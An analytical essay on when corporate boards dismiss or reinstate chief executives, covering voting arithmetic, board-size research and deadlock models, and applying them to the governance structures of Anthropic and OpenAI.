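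These definitions describe a chief executive's power while in office. In June 2014 Demoulas could no longer make any decisions for the company, yet the stores closed on his behalf. A chief executive can therefore lose formal power over the board without becoming easier to remove for good. Stronger shareholders do not always help the board either, because their influence works against a dismissal if they think the company is worth much less without its chief executive.

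### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the company's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Within five days, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive with a new initial board, which kept only one of the directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo.

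Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia is recorded as a resignation, which the company's chair, Harvey Jones, said was voluntary (Hanson, *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback Hours After He Offers to Return*). Tian (2026), in *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*, calls it an ouster. The directors have not disclosed what they told Huang before he resigned, which would determine whether he was in effect dismissed.

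On 17 November, Huang publicly offered to return. Hours later, Jones said that the board did not intend to reinstate him. But *‘We’ve got this’* (Dina, 2026) describes a Semafor report that three directors were pushing for his return. Six days later, all ten directors voted to bring him back, according to *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). If all ten attended, a majority required six votes. If Semafor was right, the three directors needed at least three of the other seven to join them. The vote does not show how many of those seven had been persuaded and how many simply joined the winning side.

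The directors were under pressure from several sides. Scribner (2026), in *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang*, reports that the company's market value had fallen by more than $2.5 trillion from its peak and the shares rose more than 30% on the day Huang returned. A petition for his return had over 180,000 signatures. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, was running the company and was a candidate for the permanent job, but some people doubted that she could match Huang's technical ability.

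President Donald Trump claimed credit for the reversal. "I believe my intervention was very important," he said in an interview quoted in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). Nvidia confirmed that its board had received input from senior levels of the government, and said this had satisfied the board that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Trump has no vote on Nvidia's board, but his administration enforces the export controls that limit the company's sales to China. Investors, technology executives and the government all wanted Huang reinstated that week, so it is impossible to say whose pressure was decisive.

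Nvidia reported during Huang's absence that its quarterly revenue had doubled. This was weak evidence that the company could manage without him, because the quarter had ended while he was still in charge.

### How often chief executives return

Chief executives rarely return to the job, however they left it. Researchers at the University of North Carolina found 167 returns among 6,429 chief executives of S&P 1500 companies between 1992 and 2017, or 2.6%, according to Fortune (2020). The count includes people who went from chief executive to co-chief executive and back.

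Boards often turn to a former chief executive in a crisis, after the successor has resigned or been fired. *Boomerang CEOs*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains that a former chief is a known quantity, can reassure employees and investors, and needs little time to learn the business. Rehiring one can also mean that no inside candidate was a better choice, the head of the search firm Russell Reynolds told Semafor.

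Companies that brought back a former chief executive had annual share performance 10.1% lower, on average, than under first-time chief executives (Fortune, 2023), and the gap was wider when the returning leader was a founder (Fortune, 2022). But a company that recalls a former leader is often already in trouble, so its shares might have done just as badly under someone new.

Smaller counts of returning chief executives are less discouraging. Another article in Fortune (2023) covers 35 such returns since 2018 among the 3,000 companies in a broad American share index. Shareholders made money after 16 and lost money after 19. Among the hundred largest companies, *Second Time Is A Charm?* (2015) found six returns since 2005 and no clear pattern in share performance.

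None of this is good evidence about reversed dismissals. The chief executives in the 2018 count had been away for an average of two years and four months, long enough for a successor to try the job and fail. Huang was away for days and Demoulas for a few months, so their companies had hardly tried anyone else in the job.

### When a board backs down

A board is more likely to reverse a dismissal if the chief executive seems irreplaceable, which depends partly on how well the directors have prepared. The rise in Nvidia's share price shows that investors valued Huang highly, though some of it may have reflected relief that the uncertainty was over. Demoulas also seemed indispensable in 2014, when the stores closed without him, but in 2025 other managers took over and the company kept operating.

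Staff have the most influence when they can leave together, because a company can replace one cashier in a week but not most of its workforce. Walking out alone is risky, so employees face much the same coordination problem as directors. A chief executive's deputies can help solve it by telling each store what the others will do. Skilled employees may not need to strike if a rival will hire them all, an option that strengthened the staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023.

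The appointing body matters because directors have little reason to endure a shutdown if the owners are going to overturn their decision anyway. Suppose that keeping the chief executive out is worth V to the company, and that the dispute costs L a week for W weeks. If there is a chance p that the owners will reinstate the chief executive in the end, holding out is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × V > L × W

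If V is $100 million, L is $10 million and the company needs six weeks to recover without a successor, the board should hold out only if p is below 40%. If a ready successor cuts the recovery to three weeks, the limit rises to 70%. When the owners are equally likely to stand firm or give way, the board should therefore hold out only if it has a successor ready.

These conditions can reinforce each other. Employees who expect the chief executive to return have more reason to stay out, which raises the weekly cost and makes the owners more likely to waver. Directors who see this may want to support the reinstatement before it happens, because they will soon be working with the chief executive again. A board can therefore go from refusing a return to approving it unanimously within days, even if some directors still think the chief executive should have gone.

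## Board size and the weight of a single vote

A majority in favour of dismissing the chief executive can lose only so many directors before it is no longer a majority. That number depends on how many seats the board has and how many of them the chief executive's side holds.

### How many defections a majority can survive

If the chief executive sits on a board of six and has one reliable ally, all four of the other directors must vote for dismissal to reach a majority. If each has a 90% chance of staying firm, independently of the rest, the chance that all four do is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%. On a board of eleven where the chief executive also has one ally, only six of the other nine directors are needed. With the same 90% chance for each director, at least six stay firm 99% of the time.

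The table repeats the calculation for boards of other sizes, always with two votes for the chief executive.

| Seats | Votes needed | Critics | Defections the majority can survive | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 73% |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 66% |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 92% |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 97% |
| 11 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 99% |

Adding a seventh seat to a board of six produces the largest gain because it gives the critics a spare vote without raising the number they need. But if the seventh director is another ally of the chief executive, the critics again need all four of their votes, and the chance falls back to 66%.

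The critics' coalition looks especially secure on larger boards here because the chief executive's side stays at two. If that side grew in proportion to the board, a board of twelve would have four loyal directors and eight critics, and at least seven of the critics would have to stay firm. They would do so 81% of the time, still more often than the 66% for a board of six.

A director is pivotal if their vote decides whether a motion passes. On the board of six, each critic is pivotal whenever the other three stay firm, which happens 73% of the time. On the board of eleven, a critic is pivotal only if exactly five of the other eight stay firm, which happens about 3% of the time. To block the dismissal, the chief executive has to win back one critic on the smaller board and four on the larger one.

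A pivotal director can also bargain with fellow critics, for example by insisting on a particular successor. But a director who knows their vote is decisive cannot leave the unpleasant work of dismissing the chief executive to colleagues.

On a small board, whether a director misses the meeting or attends and abstains can decide the outcome. Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the directors present. If one of the four critics on the board of six stays at home, the other three can still pass the dismissal with three votes out of five. If the same critic attends and abstains, the motion fails because three votes out of six are not a majority.

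### When directors waver together

Real directors do not make up their minds independently, because they read the same news, hear from the same investors and watch one another. In the extreme case, where the critics all act as a block, the coalition holds 90% of the time on either board. Acting as a block therefore helps the small coalition, which needs every vote, and hurts the large one, which no longer benefits from its spare votes.

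A shared shock has a similar effect. Suppose there is an 80% chance that nothing happens and every critic stays firm, and a 20% chance of a crisis, such as a staff revolt, in which each critic has only a 50% chance of staying firm. Each critic still stays firm 90% of the time overall. But the coalition now holds 81% of the time on the board of six and 85% on the board of eleven. The larger board loses most of its advantage because spare votes protect a majority much less against an event that affects every critic than against one director's private doubts.

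When the chief executive pressures directors individually, the coalition on the larger board is more likely to hold. Suppose the chief executive has time to pressure only one critic, so at most one defects, and each critic has a 10% chance of being the one who does. The coalition of four then breaks 40% of the time, while the coalition of nine never breaks because it can survive one defection.

### Do small boards dismiss more readily?

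The best-known evidence that small boards are stricter comes from *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (Yermack, 1996), which covers 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Companies with smaller boards had higher market values relative to their assets, and their chief executives faced a stronger threat of dismissal for poor performance. The link between board size and market value held after Yermack controlled for company size, industry, insider share ownership and growth opportunities.

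The direction of causation is uncertain. A company in trouble may add directors for help, which would make large boards look harmful. Complex businesses may also need more directors and have chief executives whose performance is harder to judge. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu cite a 2008 study by Coles, Daniel and Naveen in which company value fell with board size at simple firms but rose with it at complex ones.

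The coordination models do not predict that smaller boards are always better either. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, a larger board knows more only if its members are honest about their doubts. Whether extra directors encourage honesty depends on how likely a director with a bad impression of the chief executive thinks a new colleague is to share it. If half of all chief executives are good and each director's impression is right 70% of the time, that likelihood is 58%, and extra directors make speaking up safer. If 80% of chief executives are good, it falls to 45%, and extra directors make a critic feel more outnumbered.

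### Evidence from German company law

In *Does Board Size Matter?*, Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023) used a German law to separate the effect of board size from the reasons companies choose it. Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Since 1976, the law has required at least 12 supervisory board members at companies with between 2,000 and 10,000 employees in Germany, and at least 16 at those with between 10,000 and 20,000. Companies just above and just below 10,000 employees should otherwise be similar.

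The main sample contains 67 companies with between 7,500 and 12,500 domestic employees, observed between 1987 and 2016. The median board had 12 members below the threshold of 10,000 domestic employees and 16 above it. Return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of assets, dropped by about 2 to 3 percentage points at the threshold. Jenter and colleagues found no comparable drop at other employee counts, where the required board size does not change, and no sign that companies kept their workforce just below the threshold to avoid a larger board.

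In a second comparison, returns at 38 companies with more than 10,000 employees fell by 1.3 to 2.0 points relative to 38 smaller ones after the law took effect. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that forcing a company to have a very large board harms its performance.

The evidence on dismissals is much less informative because the estimates are imprecise. Chief executives did not leave significantly less often above the threshold, and their departures did not respond significantly less to performance. In the wider sample of companies with 5,000 to 15,000 domestic employees, yearly turnover was an estimated 1.4 percentage points higher above the threshold, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. That range includes effects larger than the yearly dismissal rate at American companies.

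Jenter and colleagues found that chief executive departures seemed to respond less to performance on larger boards when they measured performance by the level of returns, but more when they measured it by the change in returns. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the data include every change of chief executive, even retirements.

The German results therefore neither confirm nor contradict Yermack's finding about dismissal. Larger boards were associated with lower profit margins and with acquisitions that investors liked less, so they may do harm in ways unrelated to keeping bad chief executives. The study also compares boards of 12 with boards of 16, where a single vote is unlikely to decide a dismissal, so we can learn little from it about a board of five or six.

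### Deadlock over the next chief executive

A board of any size can keep a chief executive even when every director thinks an available replacement would be better. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) explains how this can happen even if no director fears punishment for dissent. Directors may keep the current chief executive because they worry that a good new one would be hard to replace later with someone they like even more.

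In the model, the board votes twice. Each time it chooses between the current chief executive and one new candidate, and it needs a majority to replace the chief executive. Candidates differ in quality, which all directors value, and in type. A director who favours one type, such as cost-cutters or company insiders, gets an extra benefit when someone of that type has the job.

Suppose no majority of directors favours the same type. At the second vote, the board will then appoint a new candidate only if that person is better than the incumbent. A director who hopes that a favourite will turn up by then has a reason to keep a weak chief executive in office until the second vote. If neither of today's options is the director's favourite type, having a chief executive of quality v after the first vote is worth

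v + δ × [(1 + v²) ÷ 2 + (1 − v) × p × b]

Quality runs from 0 to 1, and δ is how much the director cares about the second period relative to the first. p is the chance that the next candidate is the director's favourite type, and b is the extra benefit from that type. The first term in the bracket is the expected quality of the chief executive after the second vote. The second term is the expected benefit from getting a favourite, which shrinks as v rises.

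Suppose a board has three directors who each favour a different type of chief executive, so p can be one third. The incumbent's quality is 0.2 and the available replacement's is 0.6. If the board keeps the incumbent, each director has a 27% chance of having a chief executive of their favoured type after the second vote. If it appoints the replacement, the chance is 13%. With b at 3 and δ at 4, keeping the incumbent is worth about 5.5 to each director and appointing the replacement about 4.9, so all three vote to keep the worse chief executive.

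In general, a board of this kind keeps the worse chief executive if

p × b ≥ 1 ÷ δ + (v₀ + v₁) ÷ 2

where v₀ is the incumbent's quality and v₁ is the replacement's. This is a demanding condition. If both periods matter equally, b has to be more than 3 on the board of three, while the whole gap between the best and worst possible chief executives is only 1. Deadlock therefore requires directors who care much more about getting their kind of chief executive than about getting a good one, or who put great weight on the future. It becomes less likely if directors expect to leave soon.

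The three directors already agree that the replacement is better, but they cannot promise to support each other's favourites later. Frank conversation would not solve this problem, although it can help directors who are merely unsure of one another's views.

Deadlock depends on whether a majority of directors share a preference, not on the number of seats. Such a majority does not need to block a good candidate, because it can appoint a candidate it prefers whenever one is available. It may also choose that candidate over a better one, so shareholders do not always gain. Board size still matters, because a small board can lose its majority more easily. If three of five directors favour the same type of candidate and one leaves, the other two are only half of the remaining board.

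Uber's search for a chief executive in 2017 shows the kind of behaviour the model describes, although the dispute was over choosing a successor and not over dismissing an incumbent. The eight directors struggled to find a majority for any candidate. Bloomberg reported that some people argued Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive and still a director, would prefer a weak successor because that would improve his chances of a comeback. Meg Whitman, a leading candidate, withdrew and called the board "too fractured".

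The same motives can lead directors to replace a good chief executive with a weak one. Donaldson and colleagues suggest this may be why boards sometimes dismiss a chief executive before they have a permanent successor. Directors who cannot agree on a permanent successor may still agree on an interim one, whom they all expect to replace.

### Tie-breaking directors at start-ups

Start-ups have some of the smallest boards, and their directors often represent two sides with different interests. In *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) studied 7,780 American companies backed by venture capital. They combined regulatory filings with commercial data and classified each director as an executive, an investor or independent of both. Between 2002 and 2017, the average board had 4.5 members: about 2 investors, 1.7 executives and 0.8 independent directors.

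Control usually moves from founders to investors as the company raises money. Executives held a majority of seats at 47% of companies at the first round of financing, and investors held a majority at 62% by the fourth. In between, many boards have no majority on either side. This was true of 36% of companies at the second round, when the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director.

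If both sides vote as blocks on such a board, the independent director decides whether the founder stays as chief executive. As with the five-seat board in the table above, the investors need both of their own votes and the independent director's to remove the founder, and losing any one of the three would defeat them.

Ewens and Malenko argue that the independent director's role is to mediate between the founder and the investors. A founder may not want to put years of work into a company if its investors can remove them at will, and investors may not want to fund a founder whom nobody can remove. Giving the deciding vote to a less biased person reassures both. It may also lead to a compromise, perhaps a new job for the founder, that neither side would have chosen with full control.

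The appointments fit this account. If the first round included an investor with a record of replacing chief executives, the board was 19% more likely to have an independent director with the deciding vote. It was less likely to have one if the investors had backed the same founder or chief executive before. Independent directors who joined early were more likely than later ones to have no past connection with either side, and many had founded companies themselves.

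The study has no data on votes, so it cannot show how often these directors broke a tie or which side they took. An independent director may also owe the seat mainly to one side. Ewens and Malenko acknowledge that investors can have undue influence over these appointments, and suggest that directors who have been founders may offset it. The sample is also not fully representative, because it omits many companies that did not make the necessary filings, a disproportionate number of them in California.

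When shared control of the board gave way to control by one side, that side was the investors 85% of the time. A 2004 study by Kaplan and Strömberg, which Ewens and Malenko cite, found that investor control of the board predicts interventions such as replacing the chief executive. But founders have become stronger. After the second funding round, investors controlled the board at 60% of companies that first raised money in 2003, but at only about 25% of those that first did so in 2013. A founder's security may therefore depend as much on how plentiful capital was when the company negotiated its board seats as on what the directors later think of the founder.

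### Nonprofit boards

Research on listed companies and start-ups may not apply to nonprofits, which have no shareholders and often pursue several aims. Aggarwal, Evans and Nanda (2012), in *Non-profit boards*, found that nonprofits with more programmes had larger boards. Those with larger boards tended to perform better overall, the opposite of Yermack's result for companies, but their managers' pay was less closely linked to performance.

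One reason may be that directors of a nonprofit bring expertise in, or support for, different programmes, so a larger board can be useful even if it supervises managers less strictly. Organisations that are doing well may also attract more directors. Like most research on board size, the study offers only indirect evidence about dismissals, because an organisation that rewards performance only weakly can still remove a leader who fails.

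### Before and after the vote

A small board can organise a dismissal with fewer conversations. On the board of six, a critic needs three colleagues. If each is 95% likely to keep the secret, the chance of a leak is 14%. On the board of eleven, the critic needs at least five colleagues, and the chance of a leak is 23%. The smaller group can also meet at short notice and settle the matter before the chief executive has time to respond.

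But the critic on the board of six needs the vote of every colleague outside the chief executive's side. If each of these three is 60% likely to agree, the critic has a 22% chance of getting them all. On the board of eleven, the critic needs only five of eight, and the chance is 59%. A small board can therefore agree faster if its directors already think alike, but one doubtful director can prevent agreement.

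Once the dismissal has passed, one director changing sides is no longer enough to save the chief executive's job. Reinstatement needs its own majority, which on the board of six takes two defectors, assuming the chief executive still has a seat and can vote. One defector leaves the board split 3–3, so the remaining critics can keep the chief executive out but no longer have the votes to appoint a permanent successor.

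## What the research predicts for the boards of AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both have boards so small that a few directors can decide whether to dismiss the chief executive. Ordinary shareholders elect few or none of the directors. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's, and both are supposed to protect a public mission.

### Who can appoint and remove Anthropic's directors

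Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, and its trustees are financially disinterested. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts the trust's share at four of the seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of those four needs an additional approval.

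A general shareholder vote fills the other three seats. Seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1% of that vote, so public investors cannot outvote them. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote the share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If most of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. The share lapses once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

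Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei, are two of its seven founders. Daniela Amodei chairs the board. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill that committee, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

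The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so trustees who wanted a new chief executive would have to act through the directors. The trust now has four trustees and one vacancy. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and elect new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee.

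Shortly before the listing, one of the trust's four seats on the seven-seat board was empty, because Jay Kreps had left it in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post, lists the six directors then serving: the two Amodeis, Yasmin Razavi for the preferred shareholders, and Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan for the trust. The charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The listing brought a new charter, and it is uncertain whether the vacancy or the tie-break survived, so the predictions for Anthropic have to allow for both.

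It is also unclear how easily others could overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued some years before the listing that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Under the charter that loops examined, converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent, but the separate trust agreement was secret and might have provided another way to overrule the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders hold a special class of shares that votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had said the plan would give them tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

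### Who can appoint and remove OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's business also has a legal duty to weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors, under an agreement with California's attorney general that Stokel-Walker describes. The foundation has no shareholders, and its board chooses its new members.

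Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links the appointments to a possible stock-market listing in 2027. The Chinese news item *OpenAI新增两名金融资深董事，董事会扩至10人，IPO步伐再加快* (金融界, 2026) reports that the enlarged board has ten members.

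Two people sit only on the foundation's board. Zico Kolter chairs its safety committee, which can halt the release of an AI model. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined the board and the committee in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. If the ten directors counted in July included Kolter, the foundation now has eleven directors and the company nine. The calculations below use those numbers.

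A board revolt would probably achieve little at Meta or xAI. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta and Elon Musk controls xAI, so each could replace directors who voted against him.

### How co-opted these boards are

Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. Of the six directors in November 2023, only Helen Toner joined after that, in 2021, and so counts as co-opted. The others were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. Only Altman and D'Angelo remain from that board, so every other current director is co-opted. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company began in 2021, and every director except him and his sister joined later.

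| Board | Directors | Co-opted | Co-option | Independent directors who predate the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 2 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 1 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 0 |
| Anthropic with the empty seat filled | 7 | 5 | 71% | 0 |

OpenAI scores 78% for a company board of nine and 82% for a foundation board of eleven, so uncertainty about the head count hardly affects the score.

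Taken at face value, these scores suggest that OpenAI's board has become much more tolerant of its chief executive. In the equation Coles and colleagues estimated for listed companies, a share return 50 percentage points below the market's multiplies the odds of dismissal by about 2.5 at OpenAI's 2023 score, about 1.3 at its current score, and about 1.5 at the Anthropic board's October score.

But the measure works poorly when the chief executive is a founder. It treats a director whom the founder recruited the same as one whom somebody else sent to watch the founder, because both joined later. Narasimhan counts as co-opted, although Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed him. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, does not. Brockman, who resigned in protest on the day OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, did not count as co-opted either. On both boards, the measure made the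 board look less friendly to the chief executive because it included a director with strong personal reasons to support him.

OpenAI's present score has a similar problem. Bret Taylor, the chair, counts as co-opted even though he joined through the settlement that ended the 2023 dispute, in which the directors who had dismissed Altman had a say in the choice. So does Christiano, who wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

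A better guide is who can end a director's time on the board. By that measure, the founders control three of Anthropic's seven seats and the trust controls four. It is unclear, however, how independent the trust is. The founders helped select the first trustees, which Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, said could either preserve the company's mission or raise questions about their independence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees who hope for a job at the company would have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he had been lenient as a trustee.

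Daniela Amodei's place on the nominating committee probably matters less than it seems to. Coles and colleagues found no link between a chief executive's formal role in nominations and how strongly dismissals followed performance. The trust also elects its four directors regardless of what her committee prefers.

### The 2023 dismissal as a test

Altman's dismissal is the only time so far that the board of a leading AI company has removed its chief executive against his will. One event can fit many explanations, so it is a poor test of any theory, but some findings match it better than others.

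Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal: D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner. All four votes were needed, because losing any one would have split the board 3–3. The board's low co-option score fits its willingness to dismiss Altman, and three of the four had joined before he became chief executive. But co-option did not predict how individual directors would vote, since the only co-opted director voted against him.

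The link between poor results and dismissal did not hold at OpenAI either. The company was growing fast commercially when its directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been candid with them. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust and not concerns about AI safety, although Fortune (2026) describes safety as reportedly part of the reason.

Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model also cannot explain the vote without a change. OpenAI's three independent directors owned no shares, so they had no equity loss to weigh against the penalties for dissent, and the model predicts that they would keep quiet. They must have cared about something else, perhaps the nonprofit's mission or their duty as its directors. Directors without shares may still dissent, but there is no obvious way to measure how much they have at stake.

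Sutskever's reversal shows how quickly the importance of one vote can change. On 17 November he could have prevented the dismissal by voting no. But the dismissal also removed Altman from the nonprofit's board, and Brockman left too. Only the four directors who had voted for the dismissal remained, and reinstating Altman required three of their votes. When Sutskever signed the employees' letter three days later, he still needed two more votes to reverse the decision.

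Pressure from outside the board also helped bring Altman back. According to Fortune, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The board also had no permanent successor ready, and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Similar conditions had led to Demoulas's return at Market Basket in 2014.

### What an empty seat would do at Anthropic

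The firmest prediction for Anthropic concerns its vacancy. With all seven directors present, dismissing the chief executive takes four votes under Delaware's default rule. The trust elects exactly four directors, so they could do it on their own, but only if all four agreed.

With one of the trust's seats empty, six directors remain and a dismissal still takes four votes. The trust's three directors would need a vote from one of the other three, two of whom are the chief executive and his sister. Without it, the motion would fail 3–3. If the other three stayed away, the trust's directors could not act, because three directors are too few for a valid meeting.

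Suppose the Amodeis would both vote against a dismissal, the third director on their side has a 30% chance of supporting it, and each of the trust's directors has a 70% chance. If they decide independently, a full board would pass the dismissal 36% of the time, and a board with one of the trust's seats empty would pass it 10% of the time. The percentages are invented, but with any similar numbers the empty seat would still make dismissal less likely, as long as the missing director would sometimes have voted for it.

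This prediction deserves high confidence because it is mostly arithmetic, though an unusual voting rule in Anthropic's by-laws could change it.

The chief executive's tie-break would make little difference to the dismissal. Under the old charter, it did not apply when he had a conflict of interest, and a tied motion fails without it. It could matter more in the preceding months, when he could have used it to pass an acquisition or a budget on which the board was split 3–3. Three critics would then have been unable to block his proposals or to remove him.

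The trust can also fix a vacancy easily, since it can fill its own seats. An exception would be the seat that needs an additional approval. If that seat fell empty, or the trust removed the director who held it, whoever gives the approval might be able to delay a replacement, and with it the trust's fourth vote. The trust then could not count on having a majority of its own when it needed one.

### Who would be pivotal

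If the three directors whom the founders elect all support the chief executive, each of the trust's four directors is pivotal, because the chief executive needs to win over only one of them. If each of the four independently has a 20% chance of siding with him, there is a 59% chance that at least one does. A coalition to protect the chief executive is therefore easier to form than one to oppose him, even though the trust elects most of the board.

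The trustees can partly offset this because they can remove the directors they elect. At an ordinary company, a director who hesitates over a dismissal will usually keep the seat until the next election. At Anthropic, the trustees could replace a hesitant director before the board votes. They could also replace all four directors they elect if the board dismissed a chief executive whom the trustees wanted to keep.

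This means that a majority must be found among the trustees instead of the directors. The trustees elect new trustees by majority vote, and if they decide about directors in the same way, three votes are enough whether the trust has four members or five. A trustee who wants to act therefore needs two colleagues to agree. If each is 60% likely to agree, the chance that at least two will is 65% among the three other current trustees, but 82% among four. Filling the trust's vacancy would therefore make action easier, just as on the board.

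Like directors, trustees may find it hard to be the first to speak. They depend on one another for a new term every year, so a trustee who proposed removing the chief executive and failed could soon lose their seat. That prediction deserves only moderate confidence, because trustees do not depend on other executives for their careers in the way that many company directors do. The current trustees run a health charity and a think tank, do research at Harvard or, in Ben Bernanke's case, once chaired the US central bank.

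At OpenAI, the directors who belong only to the foundation could be unexpectedly important. Suppose four of the company's nine directors want to dismiss Altman, one vote short of a majority. If all four also sit on the foundation's board, and Kolter and Christiano agree with them, they have six of its eleven votes. The foundation could then replace enough of the company's directors to create a majority for dismissal.

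A coalition protecting Altman could use the same route. If the company's board voted 5–4 to dismiss him, the four dissenting directors, together with Kolter and Christiano, would have a majority at the foundation and could replace the directors who had voted against him. Support from the foundation-only directors matters most when the company's board is closely divided. These conclusions follow from the assumed board sizes and the foundation's powers, but one more appointment could change them.

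Christiano's position as an observer adds to this influence. He can hear the company's directors discuss the chief executive and learn which of them have doubts, without having to take a side in their vote.

OpenAI's larger board also makes a coalition harder to build than in 2023, but more able to withstand defections. A critic of Altman would have to find four colleagues instead of three, on a board where most members joined under him. But if Altman had one firm ally among the nine, his critics could have as many as seven votes. They would need only five, so they could lose two, whereas the four directors in 2023 could lose none.

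### When directors' loyalty might lapse

The Chinese evidence on dissent suggests that directors defer less to a sponsor once they expect the relationship to end. At Anthropic, this makes the founders' three seats the safest for the chief executive, because the founders' special share has no expiry date and he belongs to the group that controls it. But he does not control it alone, and if four of the other founders turned against him, they could replace the directors in those seats at the next election.

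These directors would therefore have reason to watch the other founders for signs of a split, and their support could look firm for years and then disappear quickly. The mechanism is plausible, but the prediction deserves low confidence because no study has followed directors sponsored by a group of founders. Daniela Amodei's loyalty, however strong it is, rests on a family tie and a shared history, and would not necessarily change with the founders' votes.

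Directors' loyalty to the trust could also lapse. The trust's four directors owe their seats to trustees who serve one-year terms. A director who expected new trustees to view the chief executive differently might wait for them before deciding, or act before they arrived. Trustees can serve any number of terms, so this should matter only when several are about to leave.

No founder holds shares that can overrule OpenAI's directors. Some directors may support Altman because they owe him something, but a more immediate reason could be the planned listing. Anyone who joined to help take the company public has reason to avoid dismissing him just before the listing, when uncertainty about the chief executive would lower the share price. If so, opposition could become more likely once the listing is over or if OpenAI abandons it. This is a low-confidence guess based on incentives.

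In the Chinese data of Jiang and colleagues, chief executives of other companies were the directors least likely to vote against management. Narasimhan, Vélez and Vince all run large companies, which suggests that they would be slow to lead a revolt. But none of them needs an AI company's board seat to build a reputation, and in that study only less well-known directors lost seats for dissenting. The two findings suggest different behaviour, so occupation gives little basis for predicting how any of the three would vote.

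Inside directors are also hard to predict because their relationships with the chief executive vary. Senior executives can be the chief executive's rivals or obvious successors, and Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, joined the coalition against Altman. But the second-ranking executive on Anthropic's board is the chief executive's sister. We may therefore learn little about Anthropic from research that finds more successions at troubled companies with many inside directors.

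### Whether employees could undo a dismissal

Microsoft was an unusually good refuge for OpenAI's employees in 2023 because it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology. Many employees also held shares they expected to sell soon, and they would have lost a great deal of money if the company had collapsed. A walkout now would depend on whether a rival could offer enough computing power as well as jobs.

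Employees who left Anthropic would leave behind contractual commitments that Zinner puts at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Those would be difficult to match quickly. Several of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google and Microsoft, also own its shares and develop AI themselves, so one of them could do what Microsoft did in 2023. Their shares carry no general vote, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing. There is no sign that a supplier has used these rights to influence who runs the company.

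Shares could make employees either more or less willing to walk out. Those who lose money when the share price falls have a reason to demand a popular chief executive's return, and now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, those who have already sold enough to be comfortable can afford to leave. But employees who must stay several years to receive all their shares would give up some of them by leaving.

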